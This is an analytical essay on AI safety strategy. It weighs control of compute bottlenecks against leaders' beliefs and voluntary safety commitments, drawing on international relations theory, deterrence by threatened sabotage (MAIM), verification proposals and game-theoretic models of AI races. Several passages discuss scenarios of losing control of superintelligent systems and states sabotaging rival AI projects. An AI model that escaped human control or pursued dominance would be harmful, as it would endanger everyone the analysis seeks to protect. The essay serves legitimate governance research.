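# Power and bottlenecks versus ideology and commitments in AI safety strategy

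## The question and its terms

AI safety strategy is the part of work on AI risk concerned with how to use limited money, skilled people and political attention to most improve the odds that advanced AI goes safely. Strategists disagree about what decides the outcome. Some emphasise which states and firms control the things AI development needs, above all specialised chips, while others emphasise the beliefs, shared norms and public promises of the people in charge.

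The disagreement becomes clear when a funder with a limited budget has to choose. Suppose a charitable funder has $10 million left to give this year and two good proposals, each asking for the whole sum. One team wants to build tools for tracking AI chips and help a government enforce its export controls, the rules on what firms may sell abroad. The other wants to help AI companies write and follow safety frameworks, which are published policies that name the capabilities at which a company must add safeguards or halt. It would also work with company leaders and staff who want stricter norms inside their firms.

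Real funders face versions of this choice. *New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms* invited bids for a prototype that locates a chip by its reply times. Servers at known sites send the chip a signal, and because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,500 kilometres. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a grant of $240,597 for a chip export control initiative at the Institute for Security and Technology. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and its *Request for Proposals*, which closed in January 2026, listed both the governance of computing power and companies' "if-then commitments" as eligible subjects.

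Backers of the chip proposal expect that a developer without chips cannot train the largest models, whatever its leaders believe, and that a developer who depends on a supplier will accept the supplier's conditions. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* describes how governments could use this leverage to monitor who uses computing power, steer it towards some projects and away from others, or build limits into the hardware. These backers expect little from company promises. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which discusses one developer's revised policy, reported that many now foresee some effort from the company but "nothing that would much interfere with business plans".

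Backers of the second proposal point out that a few companies decide, month by month, what to train, how long to test it and when to release it. Export controls do not affect those decisions at a domestic company, which may buy as many chips as it can pay for. The decisions are influenced by what the company's leaders consider dangerous and by the commitments they have made to their staff and the public. The proposal's backers also expect some chips to get past the controls, and expect the controls to push rivals into making their own chips.

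If the chip side is right, the second proposal produces documents that companies will rewrite once the terms constrain them. If it is wrong, the first proposal slows one set of developers while the rest carry on as before. The choice matters more now that budgets are larger. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion in prospect for 2026, and the funder still expects to turn down good proposals. Some work looks useful on almost any view. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues compared nine broad views of how the world could get through the arrival of powerful AI, and judged better cybersecurity at AI developers desirable under nearly all of them. A larger American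 lead over China looked less valuable on views that aim to preserve a balance of power between states.

### Power and bottlenecks

Power is the ability to decide what others can build or do, through control of inputs, money, law or force. In the best-known short definition, from the political scientist Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957), A has power over B to the extent that A can "get B to do something that B would not otherwise do" (quoted in Who Rules America's *Studying Power*).

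In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson argued that power is a property of the relation between two parties, not of either party alone. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, which he writes as P<sub>ab</sub> = D<sub>ba</sub>. Dependence grows with how much B wants what A can provide, and shrinks the more easily B can get it elsewhere. One of his examples is a person who needs a loan to build a house.

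The loan also serves to explain a bottleneck, which is an input that AI development needs, that few supply, that is hard to replace, and to which access can be refused. Each part of the definition is a test, and the only bank in a remote town may pass all four:

- **Needed.** The builder cannot pay for bricks and labour without the loan. With enough savings, she could ignore the bank.
- **Scarce.** No other bank lends in the town. If ten did, none of them could dictate terms.
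- **Hard to replace.** She has no rich uncle, and cannot build in stages out of her wages. Either would do the work of a loan without being one.
- **Refusable.** The bank may turn her down. If the law obliged it to lend to every resident with a steady income, it would still be the only lender, but it could not use that position to make her choose its favourite architect.

An input that fails any one of the tests gives its owner much less leverage. Electricity, for instance, is plainly needed for AI, but it may not give anyone a way to steer a developer. Compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems, is the usual candidate for a bottleneck. (Analysts often count it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip.) GovAI's case for compute is that large clusters of chips are hard to hide, that a supplier can give or withhold a physical object,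 and that very few companies make the most advanced chips. Data and algorithms differ on the last test because, once someone has published them, others can copy them for almost nothing and no one can take back every copy.

Passing the tests today does not guarantee passing them in later years. Emerson listed four ways an unequal relation can become more balanced. The weaker party can come to want the thing less or find another source. The stronger party can come to want more from the weaker one or lose its own alternatives. A state that cannot buy chips may learn to train good models with fewer of them or build its own factories, either of which reduces the seller's power. Power in this sense is also a potential, so a supplier who never refuses anyone may have a great deal of it, even though an observer would see only ordinary sales.

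### Ideology and voluntary commitments

Ideology here means the beliefs and values about AI, its risks and its purpose that guide a leader, a firm, a movement or a state. The term is neutral. Two chief executives with identical data centres may well make different decisions about the same model if one thinks the main danger is a system its makers cannot control and the other thinks it is that a less scrupulous rival will develop advanced AI first. Counting their chips would not predict which of them delays a release.

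A voluntary commitment is a public promise about conduct that no court or regulator can enforce as such. The safety frameworks of AI companies are the main example. Anthropic (2026) describes its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as built on conditional commitments, under which the company should apply stricter safeguards if a model passes a given level of capability, such as the ability in biology to help someone make a weapon. A company that writes such a policy alone can also change it without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and its changelog goes back to version 1.0, from September 2023.

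What could a promise like that change? There are four possibilities, and much confusion in the debate comes from running them together.

A promise can lead a company to do something it otherwise wouldn't have done, even with no judge to enforce it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the first responsible scaling policies and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a company that has said what safe development requires will work to avoid the embarrassment of falling short in public. He also describes how this pressure works inside a firm. To stop people from tricking a model into helping with weapons, engineers have to build filters into the live product, somebody has to deal with customers whose harmless requests get blocked, and partners who resell the model must run the same filters. These people report to different managers and have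 other things to do. A published goal gives one official a reason to insist that they do this work. Karnofsky thinks rigid promises can also do harm, though, because a firm that guessed wrongly about the future is then bound to the wrong action.

A promise can also help staff, customers and officials tell careful firms from careless ones, even if no firm behaves differently after signing. This works only if signing is a greater burden for careless firms than for careful ones. If it is no burden, every firm signs and the list of signatories doesn't show which are careful.

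Third, a promise lets others predict what the promiser will do. A developer that wants to test for longer but fears losing ground may do so once it believes that its competitors will too. Anthropic hoped for something close to this, a "race to the top" in which its policy would encourage others to adopt similar ones. Expectations also put pressure on the promiser to keep its word, because people who have planned around a promise will resent its breach.

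The remaining possibility is that a promise prepares a law. Legislators can more easily require a practice that several large firms already follow, since its costs are known and nobody can call it impossible. Karnofsky hoped that voluntary practice would serve as a floor for regulation if political will turned out strong; if it turned out weak, he thought, the voluntary version might be the best on offer. (Whether promises lead to law or take its place is a matter of dispute.)

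Political scientists have argued over the first two possibilities for decades in the case of treaties. Von Stein (2005) put the choice in her title, *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, using "screen" to mean sorting. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can do both at once. Evidence that careful parties were the ones who signed therefore does not show whether signing also changed them.

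### What would have happened anyway

A promise, a leader or a chokepoint shapes an outcome only if the outcome would have been different without it. Dahl's phrase about what B "would not otherwise do" already contains this counterfactual standard, so claims about power have to meet it just as claims about promises do. A promise to test a model does not constrain a firm that would have tested it anyway. A leader does not matter to a decision if the board's second choice for the job would have made the same one, and an export ban does not affect a buyer who had no plans to buy.

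Karnofsky makes the right kind of claim, a counterfactual one, when he writes that Anthropic's models resist certain kinds of misuse more than they would have without something very like the company's policy. He was close enough to judge, but he also had a stake in the answer. Nobody can observe an Anthropic that never wrote a policy, so all evidence on these questions has to rely on a substitute for that case.

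Counting kept promises is a poor way to measure how much commitments change behavior. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, describe a school board member who finds that the orchestras in her district make few mistakes even after deep cuts in rehearsal time. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that the orchestras may have switched to easier music. States can likewise choose treaties that are easy to keep, and firms write their own safety frameworks. Downs and colleagues therefore ask how "deep" an agreement is, meaning how far it requires the parties to depart from what they would have done without it. As a rough estimate of what they would have done, the paper suggests using their conduct at the time of signing or extending the trend that preceded it.

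Comparing those who promised with those who did not seems better, but it runs into the selection effect, the error of crediting a promise for conduct that those who signed would have shown anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten careful developers and ten careless ones. Before any pledge exists, eight of the careful developers and two of the careless ones test new models for dangerous capabilities before release. All the careful developers then sign a pledge to test, and none of the careless ones do. If the pledge changes nothing, a researcher a year later will find that 80% of signatories test, against 20% of the rest, a gap of 60 percentage points. If the pledge leads one more careful developer to test, the gap becomes 70 points, of which 10 are due to the pledge.

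The researcher could instead compare the signatories with their own past, which would give the right answer in this example. But if a firm starts testing shortly before it signs so that it already complies when it does, the records will show no change after signing, even though the pledge was the reason for the testing. She could also match each signatory with a non-signatory of the same size and nationality, but the relevant difference may be something nobody can measure, such as the conviction of a firm's leaders. Von Stein compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. Doctors avoid it by assigning treatment at random, but nobody assigns safety frameworks to companies that way.

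Selection effects also complicate the study of leaders and bottlenecks. Boards appoint people whose views already suit them, so the presence of a cautious chief executive at a cautious firm does not show that the executive made it cautious. Governments aim export controls at the rivals they fear most, and those rivals may already have been determined to make their own chips, so new chip factories built after a ban are weak evidence that the ban caused them.

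### Schools, actors and kinds of evidence

Three schools of international relations theory lead to different answers to these counterfactual questions. Realists hold that the distribution of power explains outcomes and that promises last only while they suit the strong.

Institutionalists hold that rules, promises that others can check, and repeated dealings can sustain cooperation that self-interested actors would otherwise fail to reach.

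Constructivists hold that ideas and norms shape what actors want, and therefore how they use their power. They would study how the two chief executives with identical data centres came to fear different things.

The actors form a rough chain. Companies such as Nvidia design the chips, and manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan make them. Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, buy chips in bulk and rent out access to them. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time, need large numbers of these chips. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so Google appears at more than one link in the chain. Governments can license or forbid sales, pay for factories and make promises legally binding. Staff have skills that their employers cannot easily replace, and they can refuse a task, resign or speak out.

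No single kind of evidence covers all this. A formal model shows what follows from its assumptions about racing or promising, but not whether real firms meet them. Experiments can assign a promise at random, which removes the selection effect, but they usually involve small stakes and players who do not run companies. Measurements of who owns which chips are comparatively solid, but they show only potential power because they don't show whether the owner would refuse anyone access. Export controls show refusal in practice, but there is no comparable world without them. Studies of compliance cover many promises but suffer most from selection, since firms may promise what they would have done anyway. That is less likely in the few cases where a firm had to give up something significant to keep its promise, so each of those cases is more informative. For leaders, the most useful cases are departures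 unrelated to the firm's course, such as a sudden death. When a law follows a promise, drafts and testimony may show who copied what from whom, but they seldom show whether the legislature would have acted without a text to copy.

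## What realists and institutionalists argue

Realism starts from the fact that no world government exists to punish a state that breaks its word or attacks a neighbour, a condition theorists call anarchy. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that anarchy and states' desire to survive explain much of what great powers do. In his account, states watch one another's strength and balance against whichever is becoming dominant, by arming or by finding allies. Their constitutions and their leaders' beliefs matter little. Even when a deal would benefit both sides, an insecure state asks who will gain more, because its partner may later use a larger gain to build weapons.

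The best-known realist attack on institutions came just after the Cold War, when many people hoped that NATO and the United Nations could keep the peace. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, reasoned from five premises: no authority stands above states, great powers always have some means of hurting each other, no state can be certain what another intends, states want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to do so. He concluded that states fear each other, rely on themselves and try to gain power relative to their rivals.

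Cooperation is then difficult because each side worries that the other will gain more and that it will cheat. Cheating is more dangerous in military matters, where one successful deception may decide a war. Mearsheimer accepts that states cooperate, in alliances for instance, but he thinks the balance of power explains why. He argues that the standoff between two superpowers kept the peace in Cold War Europe, and that NATO was merely one form the standoff took.

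This argument depends mostly on the premise about intentions. American officials don't treat Canada's gains from trade as a threat because they feel fairly sure that Canada will not invade. Where states cannot be sure, the argument also depends on the assumption that a state which trusts an agreement will discover cheating too late to respond, which institutionalists dispute.

Realism is also awkward to test because Mearsheimer offers it as advice as well as prediction. He writes that great powers "should always act like good offensive realists" if they want to survive, meaning that they should take power when they can get it. *Mearsheimer Rigor or Reaction* (Quillette, 2023) applies this to Russia. Ukraine looked weak enough to seize in early 2022, but the invasion was a disaster for Russia's stated aims. If Putin was following Mearsheimer's advice, the advice was bad. A defender can reply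 that Putin reasoned well from a wrong estimate of Ukraine's strength, but then a leader's beliefs about the balance of power mattered as well as the balance itself.

### Information, reputation and linked issues

Robert Keohane accepts most realist premises but rejects the conclusion. In *The demand for international regimes* (1982), he started from organised cooperation among states, which at least appears to be an anomaly if realism is right. In *After Hegemony* (1984), he asked whether the economic cooperation that the United States had sponsored after 1945 could outlast American dominance.

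His answer draws on the economics of market failure. Self-interested parties often miss deals that would benefit them all because they know too little about each other, every bargain takes effort, and nobody enforces the result. For example, a buyer who cannot tell a sound used car from a bad one may refuse both. International institutions can partly solve these problems. *International Security Institutions* adopts a definition of them as "sets of rules meant to govern international behavior." They let each party see what the others are doing, make later bargains easier, and make a state caught cheating on one deal less trusted in the next. Because institutions are hard to build, states also have reason to keep them after the power that built them declines.

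Keohane and Martin (1995) answered Mearsheimer in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*. They argue that relative gains matter only under some conditions, and that an institution can ease worries about them by showing each side what the other is getting. Institutions also help states link issues, as in a case Lisa Martin had studied earlier. During the Falklands war of 1982, Britain needed its European partners to keep up sanctions on Argentina, and the European Community gave it a way to offer concessions on the Community's budget in exchange for their support.

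Realists who argue that institutions do little have to explain why American governments spent so much on them. Mearsheimer's explanation, as Keohane and Martin report it, is that American policymakers dislike realism and are blinded by a more congenial theory. Keohane and Martin find such a mass delusion hard to reconcile with the influence that realists have had on policy. Ruggie (1995) held that American officials after 1945 pursued institutional aims along with the balance of power in their policy towards the United Nations, NATO and European unity, and did so against realist opposition. A realist therefore has to accept either that beliefs shaped the policy of the most powerful state in the world for decades or that institutions served its interests.

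The institutionalist argument depends on states expecting to deal with each other again. Reputation restrains a state that expects to need its partners later, but has much less effect on one that expects to win outright with its next move. A technology that could give its first owner lasting dominance is therefore the hardest case for Keohane's theory, and many people expect advanced AI to be such a technology.

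If engineers found a cheap and reliable way to check how a rival uses its AI chips, institutionalists would expect agreements that had been impossible to become possible. Realists would expect less fear of cheating but the same concern over who gains more, so the state that expects to win the race would still refuse. The two schools also disagree about what happens when power shifts after an agreement is made. Mearsheimer thought that, with the Soviet Union gone, NATO would have to either disappear or rebuild itself around the new distribution of power. NATO survived and grew, as institutionalists would have expected, although realists can answer that the United States still wanted it and could still pay for it. An agreement that survived after its strongest member stopped gaining from it would be clearer evidence for the institutionalists.

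### How norms spread, and when they break

Constructivists object that both schools take for granted what states want. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Finnemore and Sikkink describe how a norm, a shared standard of proper behaviour, changes what states want. Campaigners first persuade a few states. Once a critical mass has joined, often about a third of all states, others follow quickly because they want to look respectable. In the last stage, people follow the norm without thinking about it. Finnemore and Sikkink call this process "strategic social construction", in which actors plan rationally to change what other people value.

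One of their cases is the landmine ban. About sixty states supported a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed a treaty that December, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. The number of supporters can therefore look impressive while the most important parties stay out. This matters for AI because a handful of states and firms do most of the frontier development.

Nina Tannenwald's work on the "nuclear taboo" concerns the great powers. American officials seriously considered using nuclear weapons in Korea in 1953, but barely considered it in the Gulf War of 1991, when small nuclear weapons might have had some military use. Fear of retaliation doesn't explain this well, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Tannenwald instead credits a growing sense that civilised states do not use such weapons. Scholars still dispute this, since conventional weapons were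 enough to beat Iraq. A war in which nuclear weapons would clearly help and nobody could retaliate would settle the question, but such wars have been rare.

Norms within a profession may be more fragile. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) expect them to hold where experts agree on the goal and neither security nor profit gives people a strong reason to break them. Their example of failure is Vienna in 1914, where workers marched on May Day for peace, bread and freedom, and three months later many of the same people marched to demand the death of the Serbs. Waltz devotes a chapter of *Man, the State, and War* to the failure of socialist solidarity that year. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager see a milder failure in the 2017 Asilomar conference on beneficial AI, which agreed on principles for development but adopted no concrete measures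 to contain risk. They expect professional norms to have a marginal influence on AI and to give way if a system would shift the balance of power or make its inventor extremely rich.

### AGI realism and a democratic lead

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that ends with a creed he called "AGI realism". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental work.) He argued that superintelligence is a matter of national security because it would give its owner an overwhelming military advantage, so America must lead and must not botch the job. He thought a comfortable lead would also help with safety, because the leader could use some of it to work more slowly and carefully. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument in early 2025. He wrote that if China could not get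 millions of chips, the world would be unipolar for at least a while, and that AI that helps build better AI might make a temporary lead last.

If Waltz's realism is right, states balance against a power that threatens to dominate them, and Aschenbrenner's strategy would have the United States announce that it intends to dominate. China's leaders would then have reason to race harder, steal American models, build their own chips or attack the American project. Aschenbrenner's argument seems to depend on China accepting defeat in a race that is justified by how dangerous China is.

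American dominance after 1991 gives his side some support. Wars between states were uncommon, and for many years no serious military coalition formed against the United States, perhaps because the gap was too wide to close. The argument for a lead is most convincing when the lead is already that large, but then nobody needs to race. The American lead in AI is much narrower. If advanced AI develops gradually into superintelligence, rivals will have time to catch up and strong reason to act early.

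Critics also doubt that better technology would give AGI realists what they want from it. The United States was vastly richer and better armed than the Taliban, but the Taliban were back in power when it left Afghanistan in 2021. States fight most wars with a fraction of their strength, for limited aims. Others argue, much as a constructivist would, that officials who describe every advance in AI as a security threat help create the race they fear. In their view, the alarm over DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025 focused too much on the company being Chinese and too little on its releasing the model for anyone to download and modify.

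AGI realism departs sharply from realist theory in one respect. Waltz thinks it matters little whether the dominant state is a democracy, because other states will fear it anyway. Aschenbrenner wants a *democratic* lead, which makes sense only if the winner's values shape how it uses its victory. He therefore treats power as a means to an ideological end. His case would weaken if rivals responded to an American lead by taking greater risks, or if the leader never spent its lead on safety.

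### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, share the realist starting point but reject the bid for dominance. They call their central idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

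If one state began a crash programme to build superintelligence, a rival would have reason to stop it whether or not the first state kept control of the system. Losing control would endanger everyone, including the rival, while keeping it would let the first state dictate terms to the rival. The rival also has ways to stop the programme. Spies can read the developers' messages, and insiders or hackers can quietly spoil a training run. If that fails, the rival can launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The first state foresees these responses and so holds back.

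Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists. They argue that burying a data centre would be a poor way to escape it, because building underground could take three to five times as long as usual and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still gain access. They say that to maintain the standoff, rivals should agree on the steps of escalation, put large data centres far from cities and find ways, by inspection if possible, to tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service.

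Two other policies support deterrence. The first treats advanced chips somewhat like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences that name each recipient, inspectors would check the chips' locations against records, and the chips could shut down if moved across a forbidden border. These controls mainly target terrorists and rogue states, which deterrence may not stop. The second is to strengthen competitiveness, partly by building chip factories at home in case a crisis cuts off supply from Taiwan.

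They dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because, with no way to verify a halt, each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged", they write. Yet their own plan calls for inspections and for formal understandings against fortifying data centres, which they model on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. They disagree with Keohane less than they might seem to, since they accept that rules and information can steady a rivalry, provided each side can still hurt the other.

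The critics attack different steps. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five papers for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. In one of them, James Fearon denies that a rival's lead in AI would threaten a nuclear state's survival. To escape nuclear retaliation, the leading state would need either to destroy all of its enemy's weapons at once or to build a near-perfect defence. Such a strike could not be rehearsed, and thousands of steps would have to go right against submarines, mobile launchers and decoys. The defence would fail if the enemy smuggled in a bomb. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

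If Fearon is right, AGI realists overrate the advantage of getting AGI first, and rivals have less reason to sabotage whoever is ahead. He makes an exception for fantastic powers such as control over people's minds. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that act against everyone. His argument therefore doesn't answer half of the case for MAIM, since a state safe from conquest by its rival could still fear that the rival will cause an AI accident.

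Karl Mueller, in the same volume, thinks stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, regardless of what it can actually do. China's leaders might be content to let America develop the technology first and then copy it, or they might doubt that Washington could control what a private laboratory had built. In either case they would have little interest in sabotage. Whether two states with the same missiles and data centres deter each other could thus depend on what a few people believe, which is a difficulty for a theory based on capabilities.

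Mueller also doubts that states can keep themselves vulnerable on purpose. America's AI industry is large, has many spare parts and belongs to private firms, so making it easy to disable would be hard physically and politically. Mutual vulnerability to nuclear weapons arose mostly because missile defence is so difficult, and no attack on data centres is equivalent to the few warheads that can destroy a city. Sabotage can also be cheap and hard to trace, and a threat of punishment does little to deter attackers who don't expect to be identified.

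Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, and their reasons also count against MAIM. Military and civilian AI look alike, and AI is used throughout the military and the economy, so inspections thorough enough to tell them apart would also expose a state's military and commercial secrets. MAIM requires rivals to distinguish dangerous projects from harmless ones. If they cannot, they may ignore a real bid for dominance or attack a company training an ordinary commercial model.

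The theory predicts that rivals will sabotage a serious attempt at monopoly before it succeeds. The absence of sabotage so far would count against the theory only if everyone knew how much rivals would tolerate, and nobody has specified that threshold. The theory would be clearly refuted if a government understood what its rival was building, thought it would be decisive, had the means to stop it, and did nothing.

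### International bodies and certification

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort the ways of governing AI by who enforces the rules and at what stage. They think four arrangements might work for military uses.

| Arrangement | How it would work | Nearest precedent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation club | Leading states keep the technology from others, agree on norms of use and share some benefits | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The members can go on taking risks |
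| Verified limits | Leading states cap their own development and accept checks | None that binds great powers in this way | Inspection exposes secrets, and cheating may pay |
| International monopoly | One shared organisation controls the most advanced AI | A failed American plan for atomic energy in 1946 | States give up some sovereignty |
| Hegemony | One actor gets too far ahead for others to catch | The brief American nuclear monopoly | Everyone depends on the leader's restraint |

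Their case for the first is largely historical. They reviewed arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear example of major powers agreeing to verified limits on a powerful weapon for which they had no substitute. When states banned biological weapons, the great powers already had nuclear ones, and the treaty had no provisions for verification. The 1972 treaty on missile defences limited systems that didn't work well, and the United States withdrew once such systems began to look viable. A club also requires less of its members, because tracking goods between countries is less intrusive than monitoring what happens inside them, and the tenth state to get a weapon upsets the balance less than the first.

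This is strong evidence for Mearsheimer's view, though the argument may be circular. If a great power's signature always counts as proof that the weapon was not worth much, no treaty could ever be a counterexample. The Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons, which suggests that at least one signatory thought them worth having. A fair test would rate a weapon's value from what generals said before the negotiations. Downs and colleagues proposed a similar test for the depth of a treaty.

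A club may not be enough for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it works best if the temptation to take risks fades as the technology matures, as it did with nuclear weapons once each superpower could survive a first strike and had little use for another warhead. If each more capable AI system is worth a further risk, a club would only reduce the number of players taking those risks. Verified limits would address this problem directly, but inspectors would have to find a violation, and other states would have to stop it, before the cheater gained a decisive advantage.

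*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and many co-authors, proposes a way to enforce standards for civilian AI without a world enforcer. An international body would certify countries, not companies, as meeting minimum standards of oversight. Participating states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips and other inputs. Similar arrangements already exist for civil aviation. Each government would keep its own regulators, and firms that want foreign customers would have a reason to press for good standards at home. The scheme relies on shared rules and information, as institutionalists recommend, but its penalties depend on bottlenecks. Being denied certification would do little harm to a large country that could make its own chips and sell to its own people. The proposal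 also excludes military AI, so it does not address the competition that realists worry about most.

The RAND volume includes conflicting views on how far verification could go. Vaynman and Volpe think an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency is the wrong model, because nuclear inspectors could visit a power plant without learning much about a country's armed forces. They prefer a cartel of leading states and companies that would mark military systems so that others can tell them from civilian ones. Members would get access to lucrative markets in return. Miles Brundage is more hopeful about verifying the most advanced systems. Each chip can do only so many calculations a second, so a country could account for most of its computing power and shrink the unexplained remainder to a size that others will tolerate. The more a small secret project could achieve, the more complete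 that accounting would have to be.

### When power grows more unequal

Power may increase the effect of a leader's values, although all of these arguments treat the two as rival explanations. Among equals, others can block what they dislike, but as one actor gains power over the rest, the outcome depends more on what that actor wants.

Suppose an actor's contribution to the future is *p* × *v*, where *p* is the share of the future it controls, from 0 to 1, and *v* is the quality of its values, from −1 (terrible) to +1 (excellent). If a decent leader has a *v* of +0.5 and a bad one has −0.5, their contributions differ by 0.1 when either would control a tenth of the future, and by 0.9 when either would control nine-tenths. The effect of more power also depends on values, because raising *p* improves the outcome under the decent leader and worsens it under the bad one.

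History gives the idea some support. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, including the Second World War and those of Stalin's and Mao's regimes. The paper defines fanaticism as moral certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. It predicts that an actor's ultimate preferences will matter most as superintelligence approaches. But the count starts from atrocities and looks back for causes, so it does not show how often fanatics with power caused no atrocity, or how much harm people with the same power did out of ordinary greed. The Mongol conquests and Western colonialism owed a good deal to unequal strength and perhaps less to fanatical belief.

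The multiplication assumes that the powerful are free to act on their values. Realists usually deny this, because a state that puts its ideals first in a dangerous world may not survive. But this argument depends on competition, which weakens as rivals fall behind. A state or company with a monopoly on superintelligence would face few of the pressures that Waltz thought made states behave alike, so his theory would be least useful for explaining the most important actor's behavior.

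Some critics of trying to make sure the right people win argue that nobody knows how to keep a dominant power benevolent. Its values may drift, and those under it could not correct them, because a power that others can correct is not really dominant. These critics would rather keep power spread out. The usual reply is that costly wars are more likely between equals than between the strong and the weak, and that the years of greatest American dominance were fairly peaceful. But if those years were peaceful because of American values as well as American strength, they are weak evidence of how a different winner would behave.

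## Formal models of racing and promising

Realists and institutionalists both assume that states pursue their own interests, so both can use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. To use it, they must state what each side would gain from every combination of racing and restraint, which political essays often leave vague.

### Two games

Suppose two states, A and B, must each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race towards a dangerous AI system or hold back. The numbers below are invented. Higher is better, and the first number in each cell is A's.

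**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so they end up with 2 each when they could have had 6 each.

The trust dilemma, also called the stag hunt, differs in one payoff. A state that races alone gets 4 instead of 10, perhaps because it is likely to lose control of what it builds.

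**Trust dilemma**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A's best choice now depends on B's. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, meaning neither state can do better by changing its choice alone.

Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability *q*. In the trust dilemma, A's expected payoff is 6*q* from holding back and 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from racing, so A should hold back if *q* is at least one half. A promise from B that raises A's estimate from 40% to 60% changes A's decision, even though no court would enforce it. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing yields 10*q* + 2(1 − *q*), which is more than 6*q* for every value of *q*, so A will race even if it fully believes B's promise.

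A bare promise may still fail in the trust dilemma. Even if B intends to race, it wants A to hold back, because B would then get 4 instead of 2. B therefore has a reason to promise restraint whatever it plans, so a wary A may ignore the promise. Bare promises work best between states that already want to hold back and only need to know that the other does too.

### Is the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma?

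In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument the AGI realists' premise that the winner of a race to AGI would gain a decisive military advantage. They also assume that states understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that these assumptions make racing a terrible idea.

As under MAIM, rivals would have reason to attack before the racing state gains its advantage. They might not attack if they did not grasp the stakes, but then they would not be racing. The state could try to keep its project secret, but the enormous data centres it needs are hard to hide. Rivals might also hold off because they expect to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety work. A system that could defeat any army would also be the worst kind to lose control of, and if it improved fast enough to leave every rival behind, engineers would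 have little time to learn how to control it. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over rival states.

The game is a trust dilemma only if these dangers make racing alone worse than mutual restraint. The paper's two illustrations differ greatly in how much trust the states then need. In its payoff table, a state gets 10 from mutual restraint, 2 from racing alone, 1 from mutual racing and 0 from holding back alone. (The table fits the game in the text only if the column player's payoff comes first.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that the other will.

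In the other illustration, America sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't, which America considers just as bad as losing control. America therefore builds it. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still sustain an agreement, which follows from the payoff table but not from this example. They could reply that the example leaves out war and tyranny at home. If those raised the chance of disaster from racing to 50%, America would need only even odds that China would hold back.

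They expect little from promises alone, because no realistic loss of credibility from breaking a public promise would outweigh a state's survival. Verification is enough in a trust dilemma, even though it leaves the payoffs unchanged, because it lets each side see that the other is holding back. They also think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI, because such a project would need the very largest data centres. That is more hopeful than Vaynman and Volpe's view of AI in general, and it would become less plausible if better algorithms made smaller data centres sufficient.

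*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the same contest as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a state's security equals its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always loses. The formula omits catastrophe on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misaligned AI a prospective one. The conclusion therefore follows only for states that give no weight to a shared disaster.

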